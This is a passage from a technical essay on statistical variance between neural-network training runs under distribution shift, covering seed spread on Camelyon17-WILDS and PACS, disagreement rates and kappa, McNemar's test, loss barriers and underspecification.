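Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so a typical new hospital might produce a smaller spread.

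The covariance between the ten runs' scores at the two new hospitals cannot exceed the product of the two spreads, which is 3.1 × 6.4 = 19.8 squared points. The estimated spread of run effects is the square root of that covariance, so it is at most 4.5 points, and it would reach that only if the scores were perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 2.4 points.

Koh and colleagues concluded that some runs do well both on familiar data and at the new hospital, but that researchers cannot reliably identify those runs from the training and validation data. They ask researchers who submit results on this dataset to train ten seeds instead of the usual three. Ten seeds reduce the standard error of a recipe's average at the test hospital to about 2 points, but that average still covers only one test hospital.

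### Could ten slides explain it?

Patches from one slide show the same piece of tissue, so they are not independent. The binomial formula gives the number of independent patches that would produce a spread of 6.4 points by chance:

$$\frac{0.703 \times 0.297}{0.064^2} \approx 51.$$

The 85,054 patches can carry as little information as 51 independent ones because they come from only ten slides. If each run got either every patch on a slide right or every patch wrong, the effective sample size would be ten, and chance alone would give a spread of 14.4 points. A correlation of 0.2 between patches on the same slide is enough to reduce the effective sample size to 51, because the average slide supplies about 8,500 patches.

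The same calculation applies to the differences between runs. Suppose all ten runs are equally good at the hospital as a whole, but each does better on some slides and worse on others. If accuracy on a single slide varied between runs by about 20 points, independently from slide to slide, the overall scores would have a spread of 20/√10, or 6.3 points, almost exactly the observed figure. Less variation would be needed if some slides supplied more patches than others. If two of the slides supplied a quarter of the patches each and the other eight shared the rest equally, 16 points would be enough.

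Arithmetic alone therefore cannot rule out that the differences between runs come from chance in which ten slides were used. The dataset records which slide each patch came from, so anyone with the ten runs' answers could test this with the cross-cluster estimator, treating each slide as a cluster. A resulting spread close to 6.4 points would mean that the runs would also differ on new slides from this hospital, while a spread close to zero would mean that the differences are specific to these ten slides.

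There is indirect evidence that accuracies on the test hospital's slides rise and fall together. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The added slide must therefore share something with the others that a network can learn, probably the hospital's staining. Runs trained with the extra slide still had a spread of 9.8 points.

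Miller and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly altered colours to imitate the differences in staining between hospitals. Accuracy at the test hospital rose considerably on average and varied much less between networks. All ten slides went through the same staining process, so a run that handles the stain badly should lose accuracy on all of them. A good part of the 6.4 points would therefore probably remain on new slides from the same hospital. But a run-by-domain effect would produce the same pattern, since handling one hospital's stain well may not help at a hospital with a different scanner or different patients.

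### Shrinking a test set on purpose

On most shifts Miller and colleagues studied, a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicted its accuracy on shifted data. They examined Camelyon17-WILDS because it was an exception. On this dataset, models with 95% accuracy on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the test hospital. A linear fit between the two accuracies had an R² of 0.40.

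They first checked whether random seeds caused the scatter by training each kind of network ten times and averaging the scores. This divides the variance due to seeds by ten, yet R² was still 0.39. Most of the scatter in their plot therefore comes from differences between kinds of network. This does not conflict with the 6.4-point spread between seeds of one network. Averaging over runs also does not remove the noise from which slides happened to be in the test set. If one kind of network tends to do badly on a particular large slide, that slide will tend to lower the scores of all ten runs.

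Seeds mattered more in the experiment with altered colours. R² was 0.77 for single runs and 0.95 for averages over ten runs, so averaging removed most of the scatter. Nearly all the networks were highly accurate on familiar data, so the closer fit might not hold for less accurate ones.

Miller and colleagues then tested whether similar examples could produce this kind of scatter. Their task was to tell aeroplanes from cats, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10.2, a newer set collected to resemble it, as the shifted data. They picked $k$ images of each class and made randomly distorted copies until each test set had 10,000 images. With $k=2$, all the images in a test set came from only four originals.

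With one or two original images per class, accuracy on familiar images was a poor guide to shifted accuracy. With 100 or 500, models varied much less around the line relating the two accuracies, and R² was 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a smaller set of originals. Using few originals in the training data had much less effect. R² was 0.89 even when all 50,000 training images were copies of two images per class.

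The experiment shows that near-copies in a test set can alone make models appear to differ erratically under shift. The 51 independent patches from the earlier calculation would correspond to about 25 originals per class, which lies between the bad and the good cases. But each of the ten slides contains thousands of different patches rather than distorted copies of one picture, and we cannot learn from the artificial test sets how similar the real patches are. Miller and colleagues call their experiment an initial exploration and leave the effect of correlated patches in Camelyon17-WILDS to future work.

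### Retraining only the last layer

In another experiment, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, examined how many different tumour detectors the same training data allow. They took one of the networks that Koh and colleagues had trained and froze all of it except the final layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. They then trained new final layers on the frozen features.

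Ordinary retraining with different seeds barely changed accuracy at the test hospital, which stayed at 68.4%, give or take 0.1 points. This is expected, because a linear classifier has a single best fit when the training inputs vary in every direction. The small variation suggests that the 6.4-point spread comes from differences in the features the ten networks learned, not from randomness in fitting the last layer.

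The results spread out only when Teney and colleagues trained a dozen final layers at once and penalised any two for responding to the same features. Accuracies at the test hospital then ranged from well below the original figure to well above it, a wider range than the separately trained networks had covered. The best of each dozen averaged 74.6%. Also restricting the classifiers to combinations of features that vary in real tissue images raised that average to 81.6%.

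Those figures are for the classifier that had the highest accuracy at the test hospital, so a developer without labels from that hospital would not get them. The wide range also does not show how much ordinary runs differ, because ordinary retraining did not produce a range that wide. The experiment does show that the features contain useful information that normal training ignores, and that accuracy on familiar patches does not indicate which classifiers use it.

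Teney and colleagues also looked for a way to choose among the classifiers using little data from the test hospital. They set aside 1% of the hospital's patches, about 850, and compared each classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy at the hospital overall. The correlation was 99.87%. Since 1% of the patches is enough to rank the classifiers almost perfectly, the number of patches evidently doesn't limit this test.

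If the 850 patches were a random sample, though, they came from the same ten slides as the rest, so a classifier that happened to suit a few large slides would do well on both sets of patches. The correlation supports using a small labelled sample to choose a classifier for those slides. Showing that the choice also works for the hospital's next patients would require choosing the classifier on some slides and testing it on others.

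A classifier chosen at one hospital does not carry over well to another. Teney and colleagues improved the best accuracy at both the validation hospital and the test hospital, but typically with different classifiers for each. In the model above, this is a large run-by-domain effect. They deliberately made the classifiers differ, so the result is not a direct estimate of the effect for ordinary seeds.

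### Four domains and one average

Image benchmarks often have more than one shifted domain, but seldom many. PACS has four domains, one for each style of picture. The usual procedure is to train a model on three of them, test it on the fourth, repeat this for each domain, and report the average score. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, give the score for each domain for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

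| Test domain | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.4 ± 0.1% |
| Paintings | 86.1 ± 0.9% |
| Cartoons | 80.4 ± 1.4% |
| Sketches | 77.1 ± 2.5% |
| Average | 85.3 ± 0.6% |

The average doesn't show that accuracy is 20 points lower on sketches than on photographs, and far less repeatable. Photographs are hardly a shift for this network, because it was pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs. When Yu and colleagues froze the ImageNet features and trained only the last layer, accuracy was 97.7% on photographs and 45.9% on sketches.

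Newer networks leave less room for such gaps. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023), a larger model trained on more images reached 96.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 88.1% for a standard ResNet-50.

The ±0.6 beside the average describes how much the average would vary if someone repeated the training and tested on the same four styles. It is small partly because the average combines four separate experiments, whose variations partly cancel. It doesn't measure how well the recipe would do on a fifth style, such as woodcuts.

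To estimate the average over all such styles, we have a sample of only four numbers, one per domain. Their standard deviation is 8.9 points, so the standard error of their mean is 8.9/√4, or 4.5 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the standard deviation is known, but four numbers give only a rough estimate of it. The $t$ distribution allows for this. With three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of domains, the multiplier is 3.18, and the 95% interval for the average is 71% to 99%.

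The bootstrap would give a much narrower interval here. Each resample draws four domains with replacement, and only the number of times each domain appears affects the average, so there are only 35 distinct resamples, however many we draw. For the PACS scores, the middle 95% of the resampled averages runs from about 79% to 93%, half the width of the $t$ interval. Resampling four domains reproduces only three quarters of the variance on average, and the method doesn't account for how little we can learn about other domains from only four.

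The $t$ interval has its own weakness, because it treats the domains as random draws from a normally distributed population. The four styles in PACS were chosen because they differ, and nobody has defined the population of styles they represent. The interval is best used as a rough indication of how little can be concluded from four domains.

More domains help quickly at first, as the multiplier and the standard error both fall.

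| Number of domains | Half-width of the 95% $t$ interval, in standard deviations between domains |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.3 |

The table also applies when two runs are compared on the same domains, with one run's lead over the other on each domain as the data. With four domains, the average lead has to be at least 1.6 times the standard deviation of the leads. Counting wins doesn't solve the problem, because if two runs are equally likely to win on any domain, one of them will win on all four one time in eight.

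Leave-one-domain-out scores do not even allow that comparison, because each run is tested on only one shifted domain. The network tested on sketches was trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, while the network tested on photographs was trained on sketches, paintings and cartoons. These are different runs even if they share a seed number. The run effect therefore cannot be separated from the run-by-domain effect, just as it cannot be with one hospital.

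Yu and colleagues recommend testing every trained model on several domains, mainly to make it harder to tune a model to its test data. The same design would let a researcher estimate the run effect. It needs datasets with more domains. They use DomainNet and NICO++, which have six domains each, and hold out two or three at a time.

Averaging over many domains should also shrink the part of the spread that comes from run-by-domain effects. The other WILDS datasets fit this expectation. The spread between runs was 6.4 points at one test hospital, but 0.4 points for microscope images of cells from 14 new laboratory batches. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ and the cell networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

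### Does a lead on one shifted set carry over?

Yu and colleagues' tuning experiments offer some evidence about leads, though between training settings rather than seeds. They chose settings by test accuracy, which a fair evaluation forbids, and measured the gain over choosing on familiar data. On three NICO++ domains, the gain was 1.26 points when they chose separately for each domain and 0.72 points when they made one choice for all three. On the other three domains, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points. The gain fell in both groups because no single choice of settings was best on all three domains.

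Part of any shared lead may come from a model being better at the task in general. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried to remove that part. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models on up to 128 sentence-inference examples from MNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset. At many points during training, they tested each model on familiar examples and on seven other test sets, including HANS.

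For each shifted set, they fitted a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from accuracy on familiar data. A score's distance above or below the curve is the part that familiar accuracy does not explain. They then correlated these distances for every pair of shifted sets, which gives a partial correlation.

No general pattern emerged. The same pair of test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not get stronger with model size. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that a fair evaluation needs several shifted test sets. The scores also support this conclusion. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of deceptively similar sentence pairs where guessing gives 50%.

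The partial correlations are weaker evidence about seeds than they may seem. They compare points within training runs, pooled over three runs per model, rather than many finished runs. Neighbouring points resemble each other, so hundreds of measurements may contain only a handful of independent ones. With so few, strong correlations of either sign can easily appear by chance. Some models also never did clearly better than guessing on some sets, and a model that has learned nothing has no real lead to carry over. For example, OPT models fine-tuned on MNLI scored between 46% and 49% on PAWS.

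Jordan's finished ImageNet runs are more relevant because they barely differed on familiar photographs. A run's score on one shifted set was almost unrelated to its score on another, except between two sets that both contain many drawings. The HANS results are consistent with this, since runs that did better on one sentence pattern also did better on others that test for the same shortcut. A run's lead seems to extend to other data that test the same learned behavior, but there is little evidence that it extends further.

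A direct test would train many runs to the end, score each on several shifted sets, and correct for noise as well as for in-distribution accuracy. Let $C_{12}$ be the covariance across runs between scores on two shifted sets, and let $C_{01}$ and $C_{02}$ be the covariances of those scores with in-distribution scores. The three test sets have no examples in common, so independent example noise does not inflate any of these. With $\hat\sigma_0^2$ as Jordan's estimate of the real variance in distribution, the covariance that in-distribution differences do not explain is

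$$C_{12} - \frac{C_{01}C_{02}}{\hat\sigma_0^2}.$$

Suppose the real spread is 0.6 points in distribution and 3 and 2.5 points on the two shifted sets, and the covariances $C_{12}$, $C_{01}$ and $C_{02}$ are 4, 1.08 and 0.72 squared points. The runs' true accuracies on the two shifted sets then have a correlation of 0.53. Adjusting for in-distribution accuracy reduces the covariance to 1.84 squared points and the spreads to 2.4 and 2.2 points, so the correlation falls to 0.35.

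## What agreement on individual examples shows

Accuracy measures how many examples a run gets right, not which ones. Two tumour detectors that both score 80% may miss the same patches or mostly different ones. Comparing their answers example by example shows which is the case, and also gives a quick estimate of how much spread to expect from noise.

### Disagreement and kappa

The disagreement rate $D$ of two runs is the share of test examples that exactly one of them gets right. Some papers instead use the share of examples that the runs label differently, which can be larger because both runs can give wrong but different labels to the same example.

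Some agreement is inevitable. If two runs with accuracies $a$ and $b$ erred on unrelated examples, both would be right on a share $ab$ and both wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-b)$. Their expected agreement is therefore

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b).$$

Two runs with 95% accuracy would agree on 90.5% of examples even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare human raters, corrects for this:

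$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

Kappa is 1 if the runs err on exactly the same examples, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and negative if they agree less than that. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) called it "error consistency" and used it to compare image classifiers with one another and with people.

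The invented pairs of runs below each took a test with 1,000 examples.

| Pair | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Accuracy of A, B | $D$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy, same errors | 790 | 10 | 10 | 190 | 80%, 80% | 2% | 0.94 |
| Same accuracy, different errors | 650 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 80%, 80% | 30% | 0.06 |
| Different accuracy | 590 | 210 | 10 | 190 | 80%, 60% | 22% | 0.50 |

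In the bottom row, run B gets wrong almost every example that run A gets wrong, plus 210 more. Their kappa is only a moderate 0.50 because runs with accuracies of 80% and 60% can agree on at most 80% of examples, which limits kappa to 0.55. Runs often differ in accuracy on shifted data, so a low kappa there does not necessarily mean that they get different examples wrong.

Kappa is also imprecise on small tests. One experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed had only 160 line drawings, so two unrelated sets of errors can easily give a kappa of 0.15 or −0.15. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that several studies reported kappa without any confidence interval. It recommends bootstrap intervals and offers a way to predict their width before running an experiment.

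For runs of a single recipe, kappa has a simple interpretation. Its notion of chance is the binomial baseline's, in which every example is equally hard. Two runs of one recipe have an expected kappa of about

$$1-\frac{\text{independent-errors variance}}{\text{binomial variance}}.$$

For Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 runs, kappa is 0.60, even though their errors were almost independent from one image to the next. The runs agree more than their accuracies imply because some images are hard for every run. A positive kappa therefore doesn't show that two runs are especially alike. To show that, it would have to be higher than is typical for other pairs from the same recipe.

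It is informative when different kinds of system find the same examples difficult. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than people did. On the line drawings, kappa reached 0.79 for two networks with different designs. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, kappa averaged 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and a ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks probably use different strategies. High agreement is weaker evidence that systems use the same strategy, because different methods can produce the same outputs, as two sorting programs do.

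### A noise baseline from two runs

The disagreement rate leads directly to the independent-errors baseline. Two runs disagree on example $i$ if one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability

$$p_i(1-p_i)+(1-p_i)p_i=2p_i(1-p_i).$$

Averaged over the test set, the expected disagreement rate is $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. The independent-errors variance is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, so it equals

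$$\frac{D}{2n}.$$

The step from $p_i$ to $D$ is done one example at a time, so it is valid even if the runs' errors are not independent across examples. It also doesn't require calibration. The calibration shortcut for two-class tasks is the special case where the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the baseline. If they disagree on 600 of 5,000 shifted images, $D$ is 12% and the baseline is 0.35 percentage points. With 600 disagreements, that estimate is accurate to within a few per cent, provided the pair is typical of the recipe. Estimating the observed spread takes more runs, because the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two scores extends from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

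Published disagreement rates can be used to check the formula. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 copies of several small image classifiers and 20 copies of an ImageNet classifier. They counted differing labels, so the baselines calculated here from their figures are upper limits.

| Network and test | Differing labels | Baseline from $D/(2n)$ | Observed spread |
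|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 0.32 points | 0.43 points |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 0.23 points | 0.26 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 0.15 points | 0.18 points |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.56% | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7% | 0.14 points | 0.10 points |

The smallest CIFAR-10 network's accuracy varies more between runs than scatter can explain. Its excess variance is about three standard errors above zero, which suggests a real spread of at least 0.29 points. On ImageNet the baseline is too high because, with 1,000 classes, two runs often give different wrong labels to the same example, and those disagreements do not affect accuracy.

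The formula also explains why language models can disagree on many individual examples and still have almost the same accuracy, since most of the disagreements cancel. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained 50 copies of BERT in each of five sizes. Two copies with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 10–11% of MNLI examples, but overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2–0.3 points. With 9,815 examples and a disagreement rate of 10.6%, the formula gives a baseline of 0.23 points.

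### Testing one run against another

Suppose two runs take the same 2,000-example test and one scores two points higher, a lead of 40 examples. Examples that both runs get right, or both get wrong, favour neither. If the runs are equally accurate, each remaining example is like a fair coin flip between them. When only run A is right on $b$ examples and only run B is right on $c$, chance gives the lead a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$ examples. McNemar's test compares the lead with that figure:

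$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If only the first run is right on 200 examples and only the second is right on 160, $z$ is $40/\sqrt{360}$, or 2.1, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. If the counts are 60 and 20, $z$ is 4.5. The same two-point gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference when the runs disagree on fewer examples. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets ignores how often the runs agree and, at about 80% accuracy, gives a $z$ of 1.6 in both cases.

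The test is closely related to the noise baseline, because the square of $z$ is the variance of the two scores divided by $D/(2n)$. When the runs differ on only a few examples, it is better to calculate the coin-flip probability exactly. If two equally good runs differ on five examples, one or the other will be right on all five one time in 16.

A significant result applies only to the two runs tested. If they come from different recipes, the result does not show that one recipe is better on average, because two runs of the same recipe might differ just as much.

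The coin flips must also be independent. Suppose every example in the test set appears in five near-identical versions, and each run gets all five right or all five wrong. A 200 to 160 split then amounts to a 40 to 32 split, and $z$ falls from 2.1 to 0.9. The cluster-robust variance and the cluster bootstrap correct for this dependence.

Choosing which two runs to compare after seeing the scores is a more tempting mistake. Among 50 equally good runs, the best and worst scores typically lie 4.5 standard deviations apart. The gap between two runs chosen in advance has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times that of a single score, so chance alone typically gives the extreme pair a $z$ of about $4.5/\sqrt2$, or 3.2. The same $z$ would be strong evidence of a real difference if the pair had been chosen in advance. Fifty runs form 1,225 pairs, and allowing for all of them raises the significance threshold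 for $z$ to about 4.1. Alternatively, one can choose the pair using half of the test set and compare the two runs on the other half.

For measures other than accuracy, resampling can replace the formula. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares several rules for sorting texts into categories by applying every rule to the same resampled examples and recording the differences between the rules. The paper notes limits that also apply to McNemar's test, including the lack of a correction for multiple comparisons.

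### Does disagreement show that runs learned different things?

Two runs that differ on even one answer compute different functions, and almost any two runs differ in this literal sense. A stronger claim, and the one worth debating, is that the runs differ systematically, so that their disagreements follow a pattern that would also appear on new examples.

The main evidence against inferring this from a disagreement rate comes from experiments that make tiny changes to a network before training. Summers and Dinneen trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 twice with the same random choices, but changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 10 points. By the end of training the gap had shrunk to 0.1 points, but the networks remained different. Across 100 runs that differed only by such a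 change, pairs gave different labels to 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when all the random choices varied.

In Jordan's version of the experiment, runs that differed by one altered weight disagreed on 5.14% of examples after long training, compared with 5.19% for runs with new seeds. After short training, altering one weight had less effect than changing the seed, with disagreement of 7.0–7.5% compared with about 8.5%. Changing only the first batch of images, or only the numerical precision of the first training step, had a similar effect to changing one weight.

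In long training runs, this recipe produces about 5% disagreement after almost any disturbance, so this much disagreement does not show that a particular seed led to a distinctive solution. The experiments do not establish how different the resulting networks are, because a tiny cause can have a large effect in an unstable process. Summers and Dinneen found no such instability in linear models, where slightly changing one weight did not alter any test predictions.

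The stronger reason to think that fully trained CIFAR-10 runs are much alike is that their errors are nearly independent from one image to the next. Knowing that run A was right and run B was wrong on one image gives almost no information about which will be right on another.

Two runs can have equal scores and still differ systematically. Suppose runs A and B disagree on 360 examples and each gets 180 of them right, so $z$ is zero. If A wins 130 to 50 on the sketches in that set and B wins 130 to 50 on the photographs, $z$ is 6.0 within each group. Scatter would almost never produce such a split. This reasoning is sound only if the researcher chose the groups before looking at the answers, or found them in one part of the data and confirmed them in another. The BERT runs tested on HANS also differed systematically, since runs that did well on one misleading sentence pattern usually did well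 on others.

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 25 MultiBERTs five times, which provides another test of whether disagreements recur. If disagreement came only from fine-tuning, two fine-tuned models would agree equally often whether or not they started from the same MultiBERT.

| Test | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
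| HANS examples that contradict the shortcut | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Models from the same copy agreed more often, so part of each copy's behaviour persists when it is fine-tuned again. Sellam and colleagues emphasise that the pretraining seed matters more on HANS, where agreement fell by 6.4 points instead of 3.5. But disagreement grew by the same proportion, 55%, in both cases.

Disagreements between models mostly cancel on MNLI, but on HANS one model can be right on far more of the disputed examples than another. The 15,000 HANS examples that contradict the shortcut have 18.1% disagreement, which gives a baseline of 0.25 points. Scatter alone would therefore put the best and worst of 25 models about one point apart. Their accuracy actually varied over a range of nearly 20 points, depending on the pretraining seed.

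### How far apart are the networks?

Besides measuring disagreement between outputs, researchers can compare the networks themselves. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both with the same random choices. They varied the size and timing of the change to measure how sensitive training is at each stage.

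The main measure is the loss barrier. To find it, one moves in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and records how far the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises above the level expected from the two ends. A high barrier means that training has taken the networks to separate valleys of low loss, and no barrier means that they lie in the same one.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same change 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller barrier. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier.

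A barrier alone does not prove that two networks behave differently. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change a network's output, yet two networks that differ only in this ordering could still have a barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could, but this did not lower the barriers. They also found that the networks' activity near the output, measured on the same images, differed more when the barriers were higher. They argue that the divergence produces "real functional differences", though they acknowledge that a better matching method might lower the barriers.

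For CIFAR-10, they found further support in ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Averaging two networks improved accuracy more when their internal activity differed more. But vision transformers (a newer kind of image model) fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 did not show this relationship. Ensemble gains are also ambiguous evidence about strategy, because averaging helps whenever the networks err on different examples, whether or not those errors follow a pattern.

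Networks in the same valley can also disagree. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still differed somewhat in their internal activity, probably because such networks can give different answers on individual examples. Summers and Dinneen trained CIFAR-10 networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let their random choices differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as if the choices had differed from the start. Final accuracy thus remains sensitive to random choices long after the brief early period in which altering one weight creates a high barrier. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different networks and measures.

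Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude less sensitive than freshly initialised ones, so fine-tuning usually starts from a much more stable position. But more pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned MultiBERTs checkpoints on two question-answering and inference tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. The language model OLMo also sometimes became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

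Given the study's results, diverging runs are unlikely to be rearranged copies of one network. The study doesn't show how they would differ under shift, because it measures the barriers on training data. Two networks might rely on the same cues despite a barrier between them, or classify night photographs differently without one.

### Searching for groups of runs

If runs come in a few distinct types, the table of runs and examples should contain groups of runs that succeed and fail on the same examples. Average scores can hide these groups completely, as in this invented case.

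| Runs | Examples 1–3 | Examples 4–6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 50% |
| D, E, F | 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 50% |

To search for groups of runs, one can subtract each example's success rate from its column, leaving how each run did relative to the others. One then correlates the rows for every pair of runs and clusters the runs by these correlations. Clustering methods will find groups in pure noise, so one needs to compare the result with results from tables that contain no real groups.

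Shuffling each example's column of results independently produces such a table. This leaves each example's difficulty unchanged but breaks any link between a run's results on different examples. Repeating the search on a thousand shuffled tables shows how often chance produces groups as distinct as the observed ones. In the six-run case above, three runs get each example right. A shuffled column divides the runs into the same two groups as the first column one time in ten, so all five remaining columns do so one time in 100,000.

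The shuffle treats near-copies as separate examples, so if a test set has many crops of one photograph, the runs will appear to split into a group that classifies it correctly and a group that doesn't. Shuffling each cluster of near-copies as a unit avoids this. Differences in overall accuracy can also create groups, which then only separate better runs from worse ones. A group is more convincing if the same runs form it again on new examples.

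Jordan's CIFAR-10 results rule out some groupings of runs. A separate type making up a tenth of the runs might have a success rate on certain images 50 percentage points above or below that of the other runs. For any two of those images, the share of runs that got both right would then differ from the independence prediction by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5², or 2.25 percentage points. Only five of the 50 million pairs of test images differed from it by more than two points, so at most a few images could be affected. Rarer types, or types with smaller effects spread over many images, could still exist.

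### When larger models are worse on particular examples

Noise also affects example-by-example comparisons of two recipes. Zhong and colleagues asked whether larger language models are better on every example or only on average. When they compared single runs on MNLI, BERT-large was worse than BERT-base on 4.5% of examples and better on 7%. But two BERT-base models that differed only in fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of examples, so seed noise could account for many of the apparent losses.

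They therefore pretrained ten copies of each size, fine-tuned each copy five times, and compared success rates. Even these averages are noisy. If ten small and ten large models each had a 50% chance of getting an example right, the large models' observed success rate would be at least 40 percentage points lower about 6% of the time. Among thousands of examples, some will show a gap this large by chance.

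To count the differences that arise by chance, Zhong and colleagues split ten small and ten large models into two groups, each with five of each size. Because the groups have the same make-up, any difference between their success rates on an example is due to luck.

Let $F(t)$ be the share of examples on which the large models appear worse by at least $t$, and let $F_0(t)$ be the corresponding share for the mixed groups. Zhong and colleagues proved that, on average over seeds,

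$$\text{share of examples on which large models are truly worse}\;\ge\;F(t)-F_0(t).$$

An example on which the large models are equally good or better is at least as likely to cross the threshold in the mixed comparison as in the real one, so subtracting $F_0(t)$ removes at least as many false discoveries as $F(t)$ contains. Every threshold gives a valid lower limit, and they used the highest of these limits. Choosing the limit from the data inflates the result, by at most a tenth according to their estimate.

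The proof requires independent runs, and five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy are not independent. Treating all 50 models as independent gave a lower limit of 6% on the share of examples where BERT-large is worse than BERT-mini, the smallest size. Zhong and colleagues then combined the five models from each copy into one set of predictions, which left ten independent sets per size. At a threshold of 40 points, the large models appeared worse on 4.22% of MNLI examples, and the mixed groups differed by that much on 0.35%. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that BERT-large is truly worse on at least about 4% of the examples, even though its overall accuracy is 10 points higher.

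A more familiar approach tests each example separately and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. With ten pretrained copies per size, this approach detected a decline on only 1.9% of examples. With two copies it detected none, while the mixed-group method still gave a lower limit of 1.9%. Separate tests need strong evidence about each example, which a few runs cannot provide. The mixed-group method estimates how many examples got worse without having to identify every one.

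Faulty labels explain only part of the decline. A better model will look worse wherever the label is wrong, so one of the researchers checked MNLI examples from the group on which the large models were at least 90 points worse, together with ordinary examples for comparison. The researcher did not know which group each example came from. The labels were clearly correct for 66% of the first group and 86% of the second. The correctly labelled examples in the first group had no obvious feature in common. The difference between the two model sizes recurs with new seeds, but nobody can predict where else it will appear without a description of the examples.

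## Tracing differences to what each run learned

A variance estimate can show that runs differ in true accuracy, but not what they learned differently or when in training they diverged. If two runs learned different solutions, the difference should recur on fresh test examples. It should also appear inside the networks, and altering the part of the network responsible should change the behaviour. If the difference arose early in training, it should remain when researchers repeat the later stages.

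### Behaviour that training leaves open

Others had already seen identically trained models behave differently under shift. D'Amour and colleagues turned these scattered observations into the general claim of underspecification, that training does not determine which of many equally good solutions a run will find.

D'Amour and colleagues' simulated epidemic shows how this can happen without any test-set noise. The course of the epidemic depends on a transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $T$ that people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/T$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with five infectious days fits them as well as a rate of 0.4 with ten days, since both give 0.3. But 23% of the population is infected at the peak of the five-day epidemic, compared with 40% for the ten-day one. When they fitted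 the model from different starting values of $T$, some forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude.

Nobody can work out the equivalent solutions of a large neural network this way, so the researchers retrained networks and compared them. Besides the 50 ResNet-50 runs, they made 30 runs of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the spread for each model in percentage points, with the binomial limit in brackets.

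| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.11 (0.19) | 0.09 (0.15) |
| Pixelated | 2.4 (0.18) | 0.8 (0.22) |
| Low contrast | 0.8 (0.13) | 1.9 (0.22) |
| Motion blur | 0.7 (0.13) | 0.8 (0.22) |
| Brightened | 0.3 (0.22) | 0.2 (0.20) |
| ObjectNet | 0.2 (0.32) | 0.5 (0.37) |

The spreads on pixelated, low-contrast and blurred images are at least three times the limit, so independent errors cannot explain them. For brightened images, the published figures are too close to the limit to tell whether independent errors could explain the spread.

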